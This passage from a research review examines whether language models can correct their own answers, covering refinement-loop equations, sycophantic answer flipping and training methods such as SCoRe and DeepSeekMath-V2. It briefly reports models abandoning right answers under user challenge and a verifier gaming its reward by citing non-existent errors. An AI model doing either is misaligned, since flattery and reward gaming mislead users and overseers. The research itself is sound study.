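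Tsui tested 14 open models that had no special training in extended reasoning. The questions ranged from trivial sums to long mathematical solutions containing genuine errors by an earlier model. On school mathematics, the models reached the right answer in 88.1% of cases when the error was the user's and 18.3% when it was their own. Tsui calls the relative loss the blind spot:

$$\text{blind spot} = 1 - \frac{\text{accuracy after an error in the model's own reply}}{\text{accuracy after the same error in the user's message}}$$

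The school mathematics averages give a blind spot of 1 − 0.183/0.881, or about 79%. The mean across all the models and question sets was 64.5%. Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model from 2025, had a blind spot of 41.4%.

By contrast, reasoning models, which learn to work through a problem at length before answering, had small blind spots. Some were negative, meaning that the model recovered better from its own errors than from the user's. Tsui connects this to the models' training data. In ordinary instruction datasets, the typical example contains no words that mark a change of mind, such as "wait" or "however". In two large datasets of reasoning models' output, the typical example contains 30 such words in one and 170 in the other.

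Adding the word "Wait" after the planted error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% without any training, so the models already had the ability to correct these errors. On school mathematics, it raised accuracy from 18.3% to 79.6%. Over the three question sets, Qwen3-14B scored 11.7% with extended reasoning off, 86.8% with it off and "Wait" added, and 84.3% with it on.

Tsui also compared the internal activity of two small models in the two versions of each test to look for a cause. Shifting that activity towards the pattern seen with a user's error made the models correct themselves more often. For Llama-3.1-8B on school mathematics, accuracy after its own error rose from 1.9% to 31.4%, compared with 65.2% when the error was the user's. "Wait" hardly moved the activity in that direction, so it seems to work through a different mechanism.

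These results are limited evidence for refinement loops because every question in the benchmark contains an error. The gains from "Wait" therefore don't show how often the word would lead a model to abandon a right answer. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, where most first answers were right, explicitly asking for a review either didn't help or made the results worse.

Planted errors may also be easier to recognise than natural ones. Tsui took errors that three small models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them to the same models as if the user had made them. The models reached the right answer in only 4.3% to 10.8% of cases, depending on the model and the source of the errors. They therefore knew enough to catch at least that share of the errors, but may have lacked the knowledge to catch the rest.

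In *RiddleBench*, Halder, Saji and colleagues (2025) found a similar gap with natural errors. They collected 1,737 puzzles about rankings, seating plans, family relationships and codes from mock examinations for Indian government jobs. They asked QwQ 32B, a reasoning model, whether flawed solutions were sound. It identified the flaw in 44.1% of solutions by another model, DeepSeek-R1, but in only 17.3% of its own. It approved 67.7% of its own flawed solutions and reached its length limit before giving a verdict on the other 15%. When it reconsidered the flawed DeepSeek-R1 solutions it had approved, it reversed its judgement on only 4.4% of them, although it also hit the limit on about half of them.

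Halder and colleagues attribute the gap to a bias in favour of the model's own reasoning. Their comparison can't establish that, because the two sets of solutions contained different errors. QwQ's flawed solutions were all to puzzles QwQ had failed to solve, whereas DeepSeek-R1's probably included some to puzzles QwQ could solve. Even an unbiased model would find the second set easier to judge. This may also explain why QwQ did badly here when reasoning models recovered well from Tsui's planted errors.

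### "Are you sure?"

Prompting a model to doubt its answer can do harm when the answer is right. Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues (2023) measured this in *Are You Sure?*, using 67,640 short conversations with ten models. Each model answered a classification question, such as whether a summary was consistent with its source, and a simulated user then challenged the answer. The model could confirm its answer or change it, and the researchers call a change a "flip".

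Across five challenges, models flipped 46% of their answers, and accuracy fell by about 17 percentage points on average. "Are you sure?" led to flips in 27.3% of cases and lowered accuracy by 8.1 points, while "I don't think so, are you sure?" led to flips in 57.3% of cases and lowered accuracy by 22.9 points. Much of the larger drop probably comes from sycophancy, the tendency of models to side with the user, since the second challenge includes the user's opinion. The plain question is closer to the review prompt in a refinement loop, and it still lowered accuracy.

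All ten models changed a larger share of their wrong answers than of their right ones, so a change was some evidence that the first answer was wrong. GPT-4 changed 30.3% of its wrong answers and 10.4% of its right ones. But about 88% of its first answers were right, so in 1,000 answers it would abandon about 92 of 884 right ones and change about 35 of 116 wrong ones. Accuracy would fall even if all 35 became right. A more accurate model must be better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones to gain from a second look, because it has more right answers to lose and fewer wrong ones to fix.

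### Is judging easier than answering?

Refinement loops assume that judging an answer is easier than producing one, just as checking whether a word fits a crossword is easier than finding the word. Kamoi and colleagues credit *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders and colleagues, 2022) with the hypothesis that recognising errors is easier than avoiding them. That study worked with summaries and trained its models on human assessments, so it isn't direct evidence that prompting an ordinary model for a critique will work.

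Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, offer a way to measure the idea. A model writes many answers to each question and scores them itself, and the researchers then give more weight to the answers with higher scores. The generation-verification gap is the resulting change in average quality:

$$\text{gap}(f) = J(f_{\text{weighted}}) - J(f)$$

J(f) is the average quality of everything the model f writes, and J(f_weighted) is the average after the weighting. In the simplest version, the model discards every answer that scores below a threshold. If 40% of its answers are right and 50% of those it keeps are right, the gap is 10 percentage points. Song and colleagues also calculate a relative gap, which divides the gain on each question by the largest gain possible. In this example the largest possible gain is 60 points, so the relative gap would be about 17%.

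They had models write 128 answers to each problem in GSM8K and in MATH, a harder set. For the smallest models, the gap was zero or negative with almost every scoring method. For medium and large models, it was always positive when they explained their reasoning before giving a score. The relative gap also grew with the computation used in the model's initial training. Medium and large models can therefore judge their own mathematics better than chance, and larger models capture more of the available improvement.

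This is consistent with the findings of Huang and colleagues, because discarding an answer is less risky than revising it. Suppose a model answers a question 100 times and is right 90 times, and that its own check wrongly rejects 20% of the right answers and correctly rejects 60% of the wrong ones. It then keeps 72 right answers and 4 wrong ones, so about 95% of the remaining answers are right. Now suppose the model instead rewrites the 24 rejected answers, of which 18 were right and six were wrong. Even if it fixed all six, its accuracy would fall below the original 90% if it also made more than six of the 18 right answers wrong. A fairly weak judge is enough to filter a large supply of answers, but a loop that revises a single draft needs a more accurate one.

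Judging also gets harder as the answers get better. When Song and colleagues had one model judge another's answers, the gap grew with the judge's ability and shrank with the writer's. They note that the errors of a model with 99% accuracy are likely to be subtle. When a model judges its own work, it improves as both judge and writer, so its remaining errors don't automatically become easier to find.

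The advantage of judging also depends on the task. Most of the models that Song and colleagues tested gained nothing on information retrieval or on reasoning tasks beyond their abilities. In information retrieval, recognising a wrong fact takes much the same knowledge as supplying the right one. Kamoi and colleagues found prompted self-correction effective in some tasks where the answer splits into parts that are easier to check separately. For example, a model can check a list of people who meet some condition by answering a separate question about each name.

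A task that is easy to check in principle may still be hard for a model to check. Graph colouring means colouring the points of a network so that no two connected points have the same colour. A program can verify a solution by checking each connection once. Yet the survey by Kamoi and colleagues lists graph colouring, planning, code generation and answering factual questions from memory among the tasks where studies found that intrinsic self-correction did not improve results or made them worse.

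Models have a better record when revising for tone or harmful content, which is why Huang and colleagues limit their conclusion to reasoning. But these revisions can succeed even when the model's judgement is poor. In *Moral Self-correction is Not An Innate Capability in Language Models*, Liu, Qi and colleagues (2024) told Mistral-7B, a small open model, to avoid bias and answer again. Over five rounds, the share of unbiased answers rose from 58.6% to 87.0% on questions about age and from 78.9% to 91.8% on questions about gender identity. The right answer to all these questions was that the text didn't give enough information, so an instruction that made the model more cautious would raise the score whether or not the model had noticed any bias. In a separate test on toxic language, the model's revisions tended to reduce toxicity, but it often couldn't tell which of two of its own outputs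 was less toxic.

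## Why does accuracy level off, and at what value?

Each round of a refinement loop can correct wrong answers and spoil right ones. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured these effects separately in *Confidence v.s. Critique*. Their confidence level (CL) is the probability that a right answer stays right after one round of revision, and their critique score (CS) is the probability that a wrong answer becomes right. Both are measured by comparing the answers before and after revision with the known solution, so despite their names, they don't depend on how confident the model sounds or what its critique contains. In *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used the two numbers to predict accuracy after any number of rounds.

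### Two flows that cancel

An answer can be right after a round in two ways: it was right before and survived, or it was wrong and the model fixed it. The law of total probability adds up the chances of these separate routes. If Acc(t) is the accuracy after t rounds, then

$$\text{Acc}(t) = CL \times \text{Acc}(t-1) + CS \times (1 - \text{Acc}(t-1))$$

Suppose that CL is 0.95, CS is 0.20, and 600 of 1,000 answers are right at the start. The first round spoils 30 right answers and fixes 80 wrong ones, so 650 are right. The second spoils about 32 and fixes 70, so about 688 are right. As right answers accumulate, each round spoils more answers and fixes fewer. Once 800 are right, each round spoils 40 and fixes 40, so accuracy stays at 80%.

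To find this level in general, set Acc(t) and Acc(t−1) both equal to U and solve:

$$U = \frac{CS}{1 - CL + CS}$$

Subtracting U from both sides of the first equation shows that each round multiplies the distance from U by the same factor, a = CL − CS. After t rounds,

$$\text{Acc}(t) = U - a^t\,(U - \text{Acc}(0))$$

In the example, U is 0.80 and a is 0.75, so each round removes a quarter of the remaining distance between accuracy and U. The starting accuracy doesn't affect the value that accuracy approaches. A model that starts at 90% with the same two rates falls to 87.5% after one round and keeps falling towards 80%. Yang and colleagues call U an upper bound, but this model's accuracy stays above it.

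The model keeps changing answers after accuracy levels off. Accuracy stays the same because the model corrects wrong answers as often as it replaces correct answers with wrong ones.

### When another round helps

A round raises accuracy if it fixes more answers than it spoils, which means that CS × (1 − Acc) must exceed (1 − CL) × Acc. Rearranged, the condition is

$$\frac{CS}{1 - CL} > \frac{\text{Acc}}{1 - \text{Acc}}$$

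The left side is how many times more likely the model is to fix a wrong answer than to spoil a right one. The right side rises steeply with accuracy. Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, points out that it is 3 at an accuracy of 75% and 19 at 95%. At 95.5%, where GPT-4 started on school mathematics in Huang and colleagues' experiment, it is about 21. A model that spoils one in 100 of its right answers would then have to fix more than 21 in 100 of its wrong ones to become more accurate. If it spoils five in 100, its accuracy falls even if it fixes every wrong answer.

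In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026), Llama-3.1-8B fixed 35% of its wrong answers on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and made 19% of its right ones wrong. Llama-3.1-70B also fixed 35% of its wrong answers on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, and made only 5% of its right ones wrong. Yet accuracy rose 25.5 points for the small model and fell 1.1 points for the large one, because the small model started with 17% of its answers right and the large one with 89%. The 17% is unusually low for this family of models (Yang and colleagues measured 71% for an earlier version), so the way the test collected answers may account for part of the gain. Across 29 open models, one revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 tests on BoolQ, 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on a set of questions about cause and effect.

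Researchers can't calculate CL and CS from only the accuracy before and after a round. In Huang and colleagues' first round, GPT-4 ended with eight fewer right answers. Reitich shows that it could have spoiled eight right answers and fixed none, or spoiled 17 and fixed all nine wrong ones. Researchers therefore need to record whether each answer was right before and after the round.

### Ceilings for real models

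Yang and colleagues did this in 2024 for 11 models, which newer ones have since replaced. Their prompt only repeated the question. The table gives percentages for five of the models on GSM8K. The last column is U, calculated from the measured rates.

| Model | First answer | After one round | CL | CS | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 81.3 | 84.0 | 95.6 | 33.8 | 88 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 93.6 | 92.1 | 96.8 | 23.9 | 88 |
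| Llama3-8B | 71.0 | 78.1 | 91.7 | 44.9 | 84 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 91.9 | 92.4 | 99.4 | 14.5 | 96 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 61.2 | 60.9 | 95.9 | 5.6 | 58 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo have almost the same ceiling, but one improved and the other got worse because they started on opposite sides of it. Qwen2.5-7B fixed only about one wrong answer in seven, but it has the highest ceiling of the five models because it almost never changed a right answer to a wrong one.

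The rates also depend on the prompt. When Yang and colleagues told Llama3-8B to look for errors, its CS on GSM8K rose from 44.9% to 47.9%, but its CL fell from 91.7% to 77.7%, which lowered the ceiling from 84% to 68%. A prompt that encouraged the model to trust its answer raised CL and lowered CS, leaving the ceiling at about 84%. Yang and colleagues found it hard to raise both rates at once by changing the prompt or adding worked examples.

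On BoolQ, the error-finding prompt lowered CL to 54.6% and raised CS to 62.3%, so a wrong answer was more likely to become right than a right answer was to stay right. This can easily happen with yes-or-no questions, where changing a wrong answer always makes it right. The factor a is negative here, so accuracy would alternate between above and below the ceiling from one round to the next.

Extra material in the prompt can do similar harm. Reitich had Llama 3.2 revise 357 of its own programs that already passed their tests. The model broke 28 of them when it saw only the task and the program, and 100 when it also saw material written by another model.

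### Detecting an error and repairing it

CL and CS each combine two abilities. Suppose the model first decides whether to flag an answer as wrong and rewrites only the answers it flags. Then

$$CS = P(\text{flag} \mid \text{wrong}) \times P(\text{repair} \mid \text{wrong, flagged})$$

$$1 - CL = P(\text{flag} \mid \text{right}) \times P(\text{spoil} \mid \text{right, flagged})$$

If the model flags 60% of wrong answers and repairs 40% of those, CS is 0.24. If it also flags 10% of right answers and spoils 30% of those, it loses 3% of its right answers per round, and the ceiling is 0.24/0.27, or about 0.89. If it instead flags 50% of right answers, it loses 15% of them per round, and the ceiling drops to about 0.62. Even flagging every wrong answer would then raise the ceiling only to about 0.73, still below 0.89. This matters because the models in Tyen and colleagues' study raised more false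 alarms when they checked more thoroughly.

One way to study repair separately is to tell the model whether its answer was right, without giving the solution. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) does this with four-option multiple-choice questions. All five models scored higher than when they had to judge their own answers, with gains ranging from 1.1 points for DeepSeek-R1 to 7.4 for GPT-4o. How often a model repaired an answer after being told it was wrong also varied widely. The baseline for these repair rates is 33.3%, which a model would reach on average by ruling out its first choice and guessing among the other three.

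Repair may get harder as models improve. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 and a Claude model fixed their errors 1.6 to 1.7 times as often as a stronger DeepSeek model, and proposes that stronger models make deeper errors. If so, a better model must meet a stricter condition for improvement with a lower CS. But on GSM8K, Yang and colleagues found that Llama3-70B fixed a larger share of its errors (48.1%) than the weaker Llama3-8B (44.9%).

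### Testing the predictions

Yang and colleagues tested the equation in 2025 with eight models and eight datasets covering mathematics, code, instructions and general knowledge. They measured CL, CS and the starting accuracy from a single round, then compared the predicted curve with the actual accuracy over five rounds. As before, the prompt asked the question a second time. They ran only some of the 64 model-dataset combinations, mainly two models on all eight datasets and all eight models on BoolQ.

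The predicted curves followed the measured ones closely, and accuracy approached the ceiling without passing it. The researchers also planted right and wrong first answers so that Llama3-8B started at accuracies of 0%, 20%, and so on up to 100%, and it ended at the same accuracy each time. When they changed the prompt to "Are you sure?", its accuracy on GSM8K fell towards a ceiling below its starting score, as the equation predicts.

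These results are good evidence for the general shape of the curve, but the test is easier to pass than it looks. The prediction for the first round is almost bound to be right, because CL and CS come from a first round. Only the next four rounds test whether the same rates hold, and Yang and colleagues judged the fit by comparing curves on a graph. Llama3-8B is the only model for which they show directly that CL and CS stay nearly constant.

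Their set-up also makes constant rates more likely, because each round's prompt contains only the question and the latest answer. The process is therefore close to a Markov chain, in which the next state depends only on the current one. Self-Refine doesn't fit this description because its revision prompt includes the full history.

If the rates are constant and a is positive, accuracy moves in only one direction. If the first round helps, each later round helps a little less than the one before, and if the first round hurts, the best number of rounds is zero. A score that falls and then partly recovers, as GPT-3.5's did on CommonSenseQA in Huang and colleagues' experiment, means that either a is negative or the rates change.

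There is direct evidence that they can change. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) had models decide in each round whether their answer needed correcting. Over the rounds, the models flagged more of their wrong answers but also far more of their right ones. Detection and false alarms in the formula above therefore both rise, and a CL measured in the first round would be too high for later ones. *The One-Pixel of Reasoning* (2026), which applies the same equation to a team of agents that revise their answers together, accordingly calls the long-run limit an extrapolation.

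### Questions that the loop never repairs

If CL is 1, no right answer is ever lost. A perfect acceptance test has this effect, because it rejects every revision that would replace a right answer with a wrong one. The equation becomes

$$\text{Acc}(t) = 1 - (1 - CS)^t\,(1 - \text{Acc}(0))$$

and accuracy heads for 100% whenever CS is above zero. Yang and colleagues simulated this by using the known answers to stop revising a question once the model had it right, and the measured curves again matched the prediction.

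The conclusion holds only if the model has some chance of correcting every wrong answer. For example, a model might answer 1,000 questions and get 300 wrong that it can never fix. It starts with 560 of the other 700 right, and each round fixes half of the remaining 140. The first round corrects 70 of the 440 wrong answers, so the measured CS is about 16%. From that CS, the equation predicts an accuracy of 81.5% after five rounds and 100% in the end. The actual accuracy is 69.6% after five rounds and levels off at 70%. The average CS falls from round to round (the second round fixes 35 of 370, or 9%) because the fixable errors run out and the unfixable ones stay.

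Yang and colleagues begin with a version of the equation that avoids the problem by giving each question its own two rates. The problem arises when averages replace these rates. Reitich found a real case when combining the measured effects of two successive steps, each carried out by a different model. For one group of problems, pairs of linear equations, average rates overestimated the final accuracy by 12 points, while rates measured for that group alone overestimated it by less than 2 points.

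### Eighty rounds on hard problems

Yang and colleagues write that their theory "almost announces the death of intrinsic self-correction", since the ceilings they measured were not very high. In *Deep Self-Evolving Reasoning*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2025) start from the same equation but are more hopeful, because even a ceiling of 40% is a large improvement on a problem that a model almost never solves.

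The experiment used an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model derived from DeepSeek-R1 and 60 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. The model checked its solution and then rewrote it, for up to 80 rounds, in 64 independent runs. Average accuracy rose from 82.8% to 89.3% on the 2024 problems and from 74.4% to 83.4% on the 2025 problems. On nine of the 60 problems, even a majority vote over 128 separate attempts had given the wrong answer. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on each of these nine, at first and over the last ten rounds.

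| Problem | First answers | Last ten rounds | Majority vote at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side of a hexagon | 18.1 | 80.2 | Right |
| Circles in a triangle | 6.3 | 65.3 | Right |
| Rectangles in a 12-sided figure | 0.6 | 0.2 | Wrong |
| Intersections of two graphs | 0 | 0 | Wrong |
| Sequence of fractions | 7.5 | 40.2 | Right |
| Regions of a divided disk | 7.5 | 20.0 | Right |
| Function with two lowest points | 3.8 | 6.3 | Wrong |
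| Sums of three cubes | 0.6 | 0 | Wrong |
| Distances in a pentagon | 0 | 25.2 | Right |

A single average rate would hide the differences between rows. Accuracy on three problems stayed at or near zero even after many revisions. The pentagon problem also started at zero, yet about a quarter of its late answers were right, so a model's failure to solve a problem in 128 attempts doesn't prove that it can never repair its answer. Progress on that problem was very slow, and one run of 80 rounds used about 10 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write).

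If CS for a problem is greater than 1 − CL, the equation puts its ceiling above 50%, so more than half of the drafts will be right after many rounds. This is weaker than the claim by Liu and colleagues that the process is guaranteed to converge to a correct solution if improvement is even slightly more likely than degradation. Any single run can still switch between right and wrong answers, which is why they take a vote. The vote also succeeded on three problems where fewer than half of the late answers were right, because the wrong answers differed from one another.

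Using the model's own checks to decide when to stop worked less well. Liu and colleagues tried an existing procedure that accepts a solution after five successful checks in a row and gives up after ten failures in a row. It solved two of the nine problems, often giving up too early and sometimes accepting a wrong solution. They show that if a wrong solution is at least as likely to pass all five checks as the model is to repair it in one revision, a run that starts from a wrong solution has at most a 50% chance of ending with a right one. For example, a wrong solution that passes each check 60% of the time passes five in a row about 8% of the time, so this limit applies if the model repairs only 5% of its wrong solutions per revision.

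### Deciding question by question

If each question has its own ceiling, a system could revise only when the first answer's chance of being right is likely to be below it. In *MarkovScale*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) train small networks to estimate, for each question, the chance that the first answer is right and the chances that a revision will fix a wrong answer or spoil a right one. Their system keeps the first answer if its estimated chance of being right exceeds the ceiling by a margin that allows for noise and any influence of earlier drafts. Otherwise it revises until it reaches a target accuracy. They report better results than other revision and voting methods on five benchmarks with three models.

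Zhang's results suggest that such estimates help only in some cases. For Qwen2.5-7B on BoolQ, revising every answer cut accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, while a learned rule for choosing when to revise raised it to 86.0%. For Qwen3-Coder-30B on questions about cause and effect, revising every answer raised accuracy from 56.1% to 83.7%, but the learned rule left it at 56.1%. Zhang calls these comparisons exploratory because the surviving records are not enough to confirm that every rule was tested on questions it had not been tuned on.

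## Do models trained to reason and to check themselves correct themselves better?

Changing the prompt rarely raises both CL and CS, but training might. The simplest way to train a model to revise is to fine-tune it (train it further) on examples of wrong answers followed by corrected ones. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) tried this with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*. It hardly worked, so they developed SCoRe to replace it.

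### Why training on corrected answers falls short

The researchers built two sets of training examples. For the first, they had the untrained model answer many mathematics problems and then revise its answers, and they kept only the cases where it turned a wrong answer into a right one. For the second, they paired wrong answers with right answers to the same problem. They also tried adding examples in which both answers were right, to teach the model when to leave an answer alone.

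At test time, the model attempted a problem from MATH and was then told that its solution might contain an error and that it should correct the error, "if any". The table gives percentages of the 500 test problems.

| Training | First attempt right | Second attempt right | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6 | 41.4 | 4.6 | 15.8 |
| Successful corrections | 55.4 | 41.2 | 5.4 | 19.6 |
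| Successful corrections and unchanged right answers | 53.6 | 54.0 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| Wrong answers paired with right ones | 52.4 | 54.2 | 5.4 | 3.6 |
| Wrong-right pairs and unchanged right answers | 55.0 | 55.0 | 0 | 0 |
| SCoRe | 60.0 | 64.4 | 5.8 | 1.4 |

Before it was trained to correct itself, the model fixed 23 wrong answers and made 79 right answers wrong. Training it on successful corrections made it spoil even more right answers, probably because every example showed an answer being changed. Adding examples in which a right answer was left unchanged prevented most of the damage, but in one case the model stopped changing its answers at all.

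Kumar and colleagues identify two causes. One is distribution shift. The training examples contain mistakes the model made before training, and training changes which mistakes it makes. During fine-tuning on wrong-right pairs, the model got better at correcting a fixed set of old answers but worse at correcting its own new ones. Similarly, in code, fine-tuning raised Gemini 1.0 Pro's success at repairing another model's programs from 47.3% to 59.8%, but when it revised its own programs, its accuracy fell by 1.8 points.

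They call the other cause behaviour collapse. The model learns to write the best first answer it can and then repeat it with few or no edits. This works well on the training problems but teaches the model nothing about revising.

### Reinforcement learning over two attempts

In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. The model therefore trains on its current mistakes, which removes the mismatch. It can still collapse into repeating its first answer, because it can earn full reward on the training problems either by correcting a wrong first answer or by copying a right one. When the researchers rewarded only the second attempt, both attempts improved but the gap between them didn't grow.

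SCoRe deals with this in two stages. In the first, training rewards a right second answer and penalises any change in how the model writes its first:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\left[\, r_2 - \beta\, D_{KL}\big(\pi(y_1 \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)\big) \right]$$

Here r₂ is 1 if the second answer is right and 0 otherwise, π is the model in training, π_ref is the original model, and D_KL measures how much their first answers to problem x differ. The weight β is large, so the model can't gain much reward by improving its first answer and has to learn to revise it.

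The second stage rewards both attempts and adds a bonus for progress:

$$\text{reward} = r_1 + r_2 + \alpha\,(r_2 - r_1)$$

If α is 2, for example, changing a wrong answer to a right one earns a total of 3 points over both attempts instead of 1, and changing a right answer to a wrong one loses a point instead of earning one. Two right answers still earn 2. The first attempt was right 60.0% of the time with or without the bonus, even though the bonus seems to encourage deliberate mistakes by giving more points for a wrong answer followed by a right one than for two right ones.

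In one example, a model trained this way is asked to find the remainder when (n+2)(n+4)(n+6) is divided by 7, given that n leaves a remainder of 2. It reduces the product to 4 × 6 × 8 = 192 and wrongly answers 1. On its second attempt, it replaces the 8 with 1, which leaves the same remainder when divided by 7, and correctly gets 3.

With SCoRe, the model fixed 29 of the 500 answers and changed seven from right to wrong, a gain of 4.4 points between attempts. The paper's headline figure of 15.6 points is larger because it is a comparison with the model before SCoRe training, which lost 11.2 points when it revised. That loss depends on the prompt, as the same model lost only one point with a Self-Refine prompt.

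Most of the improvement came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones. The counts imply that CL rose from 70% to 98%, while CS rose only from about 10% to 14.5%. If these rates held over many rounds, the ceiling would rise from 24% to 86%. However, Kumar and colleagues trained the model for a single revision and warn that later ones may be less effective.

Both training stages mattered. Second-attempt accuracy was 61.4% without the first stage and 62.6% without the bonus. Ordinary reinforcement learning on single answers gave the best first attempt, 61.8%, but revision then lowered accuracy to 59.4%. On HumanEval, SCoRe's accuracy rose from 52.4% to 64.6% between attempts, although the training used a different set of programming problems. The model without SCoRe training gained 3 points.

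### Training for open-ended answers

SCoRe needs a program that can tell right answers from wrong ones, which isn't available for essays or advice. In *Evolving LLMs’ Self-Refinement Capability via Iterative Preference Optimization*, Zeng, Cui and colleagues (2025) instead use pairs of answers, one preferred to the other. They first checked whether three small chat models could already refine their answers. With each of three prompts, a reward model (a model trained to score answers) scored every chat model's third revision lower on average than its first answer.

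The EVOLVE method trains Llama-3.1-8B to write the preferred answer both when it sees only the question and when it also sees the worse answer. The model then answers new questions and revises each answer three times. A reward model scores the four versions, EVOLVE uses the scores to form new pairs of preferred and worse answers, and the training repeats.

After two repetitions, the model's first answers won 45.0% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, an automatic test of general instructions, and its third revisions won 62.3%. The reward model helped but was not essential. In a simpler version, the researchers assumed that the last revision was always better than the first answer, and refinement still raised the win rate from 28.4% to 41.3%. These win rates come from an automatic evaluator, so they have the same weakness as Self-Refine's.

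On mathematics, which was not the focus of the training, the gain from revising shrank as training improved the first answers. After the initial fine-tuning, three revisions raised accuracy on MATH from 32.8% to 45.5%. At the end of training, they raised it from 48.7% to 50.1%. The researchers' own version of SCoRe, trained on the same general tasks, rose from 39.5% on the first attempt to the same 50.1%.

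In EVOLVE, the model revises its answers without first writing a critique. It improved less when it wrote an assessment of each answer before revising, and Zeng and colleagues attribute this to the model's poor judgement of its own work.

### Training a model to judge its own proofs

In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) train that judgement directly. They work on mathematical proofs in ordinary language, where a correct final answer doesn't guarantee correct reasoning and many problems have no final answer to check. When they asked a model to write a proof and assess it in one response, it tended to say the proof was correct even when a separate verifier easily found flaws.

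They trained the verifier on proofs that mathematicians had scored 1 (complete), 0.5 (minor errors) or 0 (fatal errors). At first, the verifier could earn full reward by giving a flawed proof the right score while citing errors that didn't exist, so they trained another model to check whether the cited errors were real and included its assessment in the reward. That model's average score for the quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier scored proofs no less accurately than before.

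The proof-writing model then learned from a reward with two parts:

$$R = 0.76\,s + 0.24\,(1 - |s' - s|)\,m$$

where s is the verifier's score for the proof, s′ is the score the model gives itself, and m is the quality of its written assessment. (The reward also requires the correct format.) A fatally flawed proof that the model calls perfect earns nothing. If the model accurately describes the flaws, it earns 0.24, and a perfect proof that it recognises as perfect earns 1. Admitting an error is therefore better than hiding it, but repairing the error is better still.

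To solve a problem, the model writes a proof, assesses it and revises it until it gives the proof a perfect score or has made eight attempts. Shao and colleagues tested this on 31 problems proposed for the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, with 32 separate runs per problem. The average score of the final proofs rose substantially when the model could make more attempts. The proofs it rated highest were also much better than average, so its ratings helped identify better proofs.

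This is intrinsic self-correction at the time of use, since the model receives no outside information. The scores come from the researchers' own verifier, which the model had learned to satisfy, so some of the rise might reflect errors that both miss. The extra attempts also gave the model more room to write, which matters because a single attempt on these problems often ran out of space before the model could fix the errors it had found.

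In its best-known results, which human experts graded, the model solved five of six problems from the 2025 Olympiad and scored 118 of 120 points on the 2024 Putnam, an American undergraduate competition. These results came from a much larger search, which started with 64 proofs per problem and 64 assessments of each proof, then revised the best-scoring proofs for up to 16 rounds. They are better evidence that the model can judge proofs than that a simple loop can repair them.

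### Training agents to recover from failures

Other recent methods train agents, which get information from tools and users as they work. For *Agent-Reflex*, Dong, Yang and colleagues (2026) built 557 simulated services and made their tools fail in ways based on 24,510 error messages that agents had received in existing tests. Nine models attempted tasks in these services. An analyser model then compared successful and failed attempts at the same task and wrote rules for recovering from the failures.

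To create a training example, the researchers return the service to its state just before an agent's first mistake and show the agent the relevant rule. They keep the continuation only if a verifier confirms that it completes the task. They then delete the rule from the example, so the agent has to learn to recover without the hint. In other examples, the agent starts the task again or receives a correction from a simulated user. In a final stage of reinforcement learning, the agent trains with a mix of working and failing tools.

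This training raised the average score of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, from 40.2 to 58.6 on five tests of tool use, and from 12.3 to 29.1 on two tests with unreliable tools and users. Reflexion without the training reached 44.7 and 13.7. Another method, which trained the same model in simulated services but without the lessons in recovery, reached 53.6 on the five tool-use tests, so much of the gain there may come from practice with tools. The lessons still seem to help, because when Dong and colleagues removed the examples of recovering from a mistake midway, the score on one of the two tests with unreliable tools and users fell from 45.9 to 41.3.

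*Agent-Reflex* therefore shows that a model can learn to use external feedback better, which is a different skill from finding an error unaided. *Closing the Reflection Gap* (2026) shows the same by training agents to predict whether their answer is correct after seeing the environment's response. A combined measure of accuracy and self-assessment rose from 73.0% to 76.5%.

### Revision inside one chain of thought

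A reasoning model can revise its answer without a second prompt. Before its final response, it writes out its working in a long chain of thought, where it may reach an answer, write "wait", check the answer and try another method. Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, measured how much this checking contributes. They collected 3,427 chains of thought from each of eight open reasoning models on five sets of mathematics problems, and used another model to mark every point where an answer appeared. Human reviewers agreed with 94% of the marks in a sample.

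Everything after the first answer counted as reflection. More than 90% of reflections left the answer unchanged, and for most models fewer than 2% changed a wrong answer to a right one. Reflection made up 16.8% to 47.8% of the text and added 1.4 to 3.5 points of accuracy.

The small gain in accuracy is better evidence than the 90% figure that reflection corrects few errors, because these models were usually right on the easier sets, and a model should confirm a right answer.

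The method also can't detect corrections a model makes before its first answer. On harder problems, the first answer came later in the chain, so the method may have missed more of the useful checking. This could help explain why the result differs from that of *Self-Correction Bench*, where reasoning models recovered well from errors planted at the start of their replies.

Kang and colleagues then asked why training on long chains of thought helps if the reflections in them rarely change anything. They fine-tuned two small models on chains cut off after the first answer, the second, and so on up to the sixth, keeping the total amount of text the same. Accuracy was about 4 points higher with the longest chains than with the shortest. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of this and better reflection for only 0.3. Reinforcement learning had a similar effect on two other models, raising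 first-answer accuracy by 4.6 and 7.7 points and the contribution of reflection by 0.3 points or less.

They also varied the share of training examples that contained a successful correction, from none to all. In every case, the models corrected a wrong answer at the next opportunity only about 4% to 6% of the time. As with SCoRe's baselines, training on successful corrections did not teach the models to correct themselves.

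When the researchers cut off Qwen3-8B's reflection by stopping it at its first answer, it wrote 29.9% less text, but its average accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.9%. The largest drop, 5.8 points, was on the 2025 AIME problems, the hardest set for this model.

### Asking recent models to refine their answers

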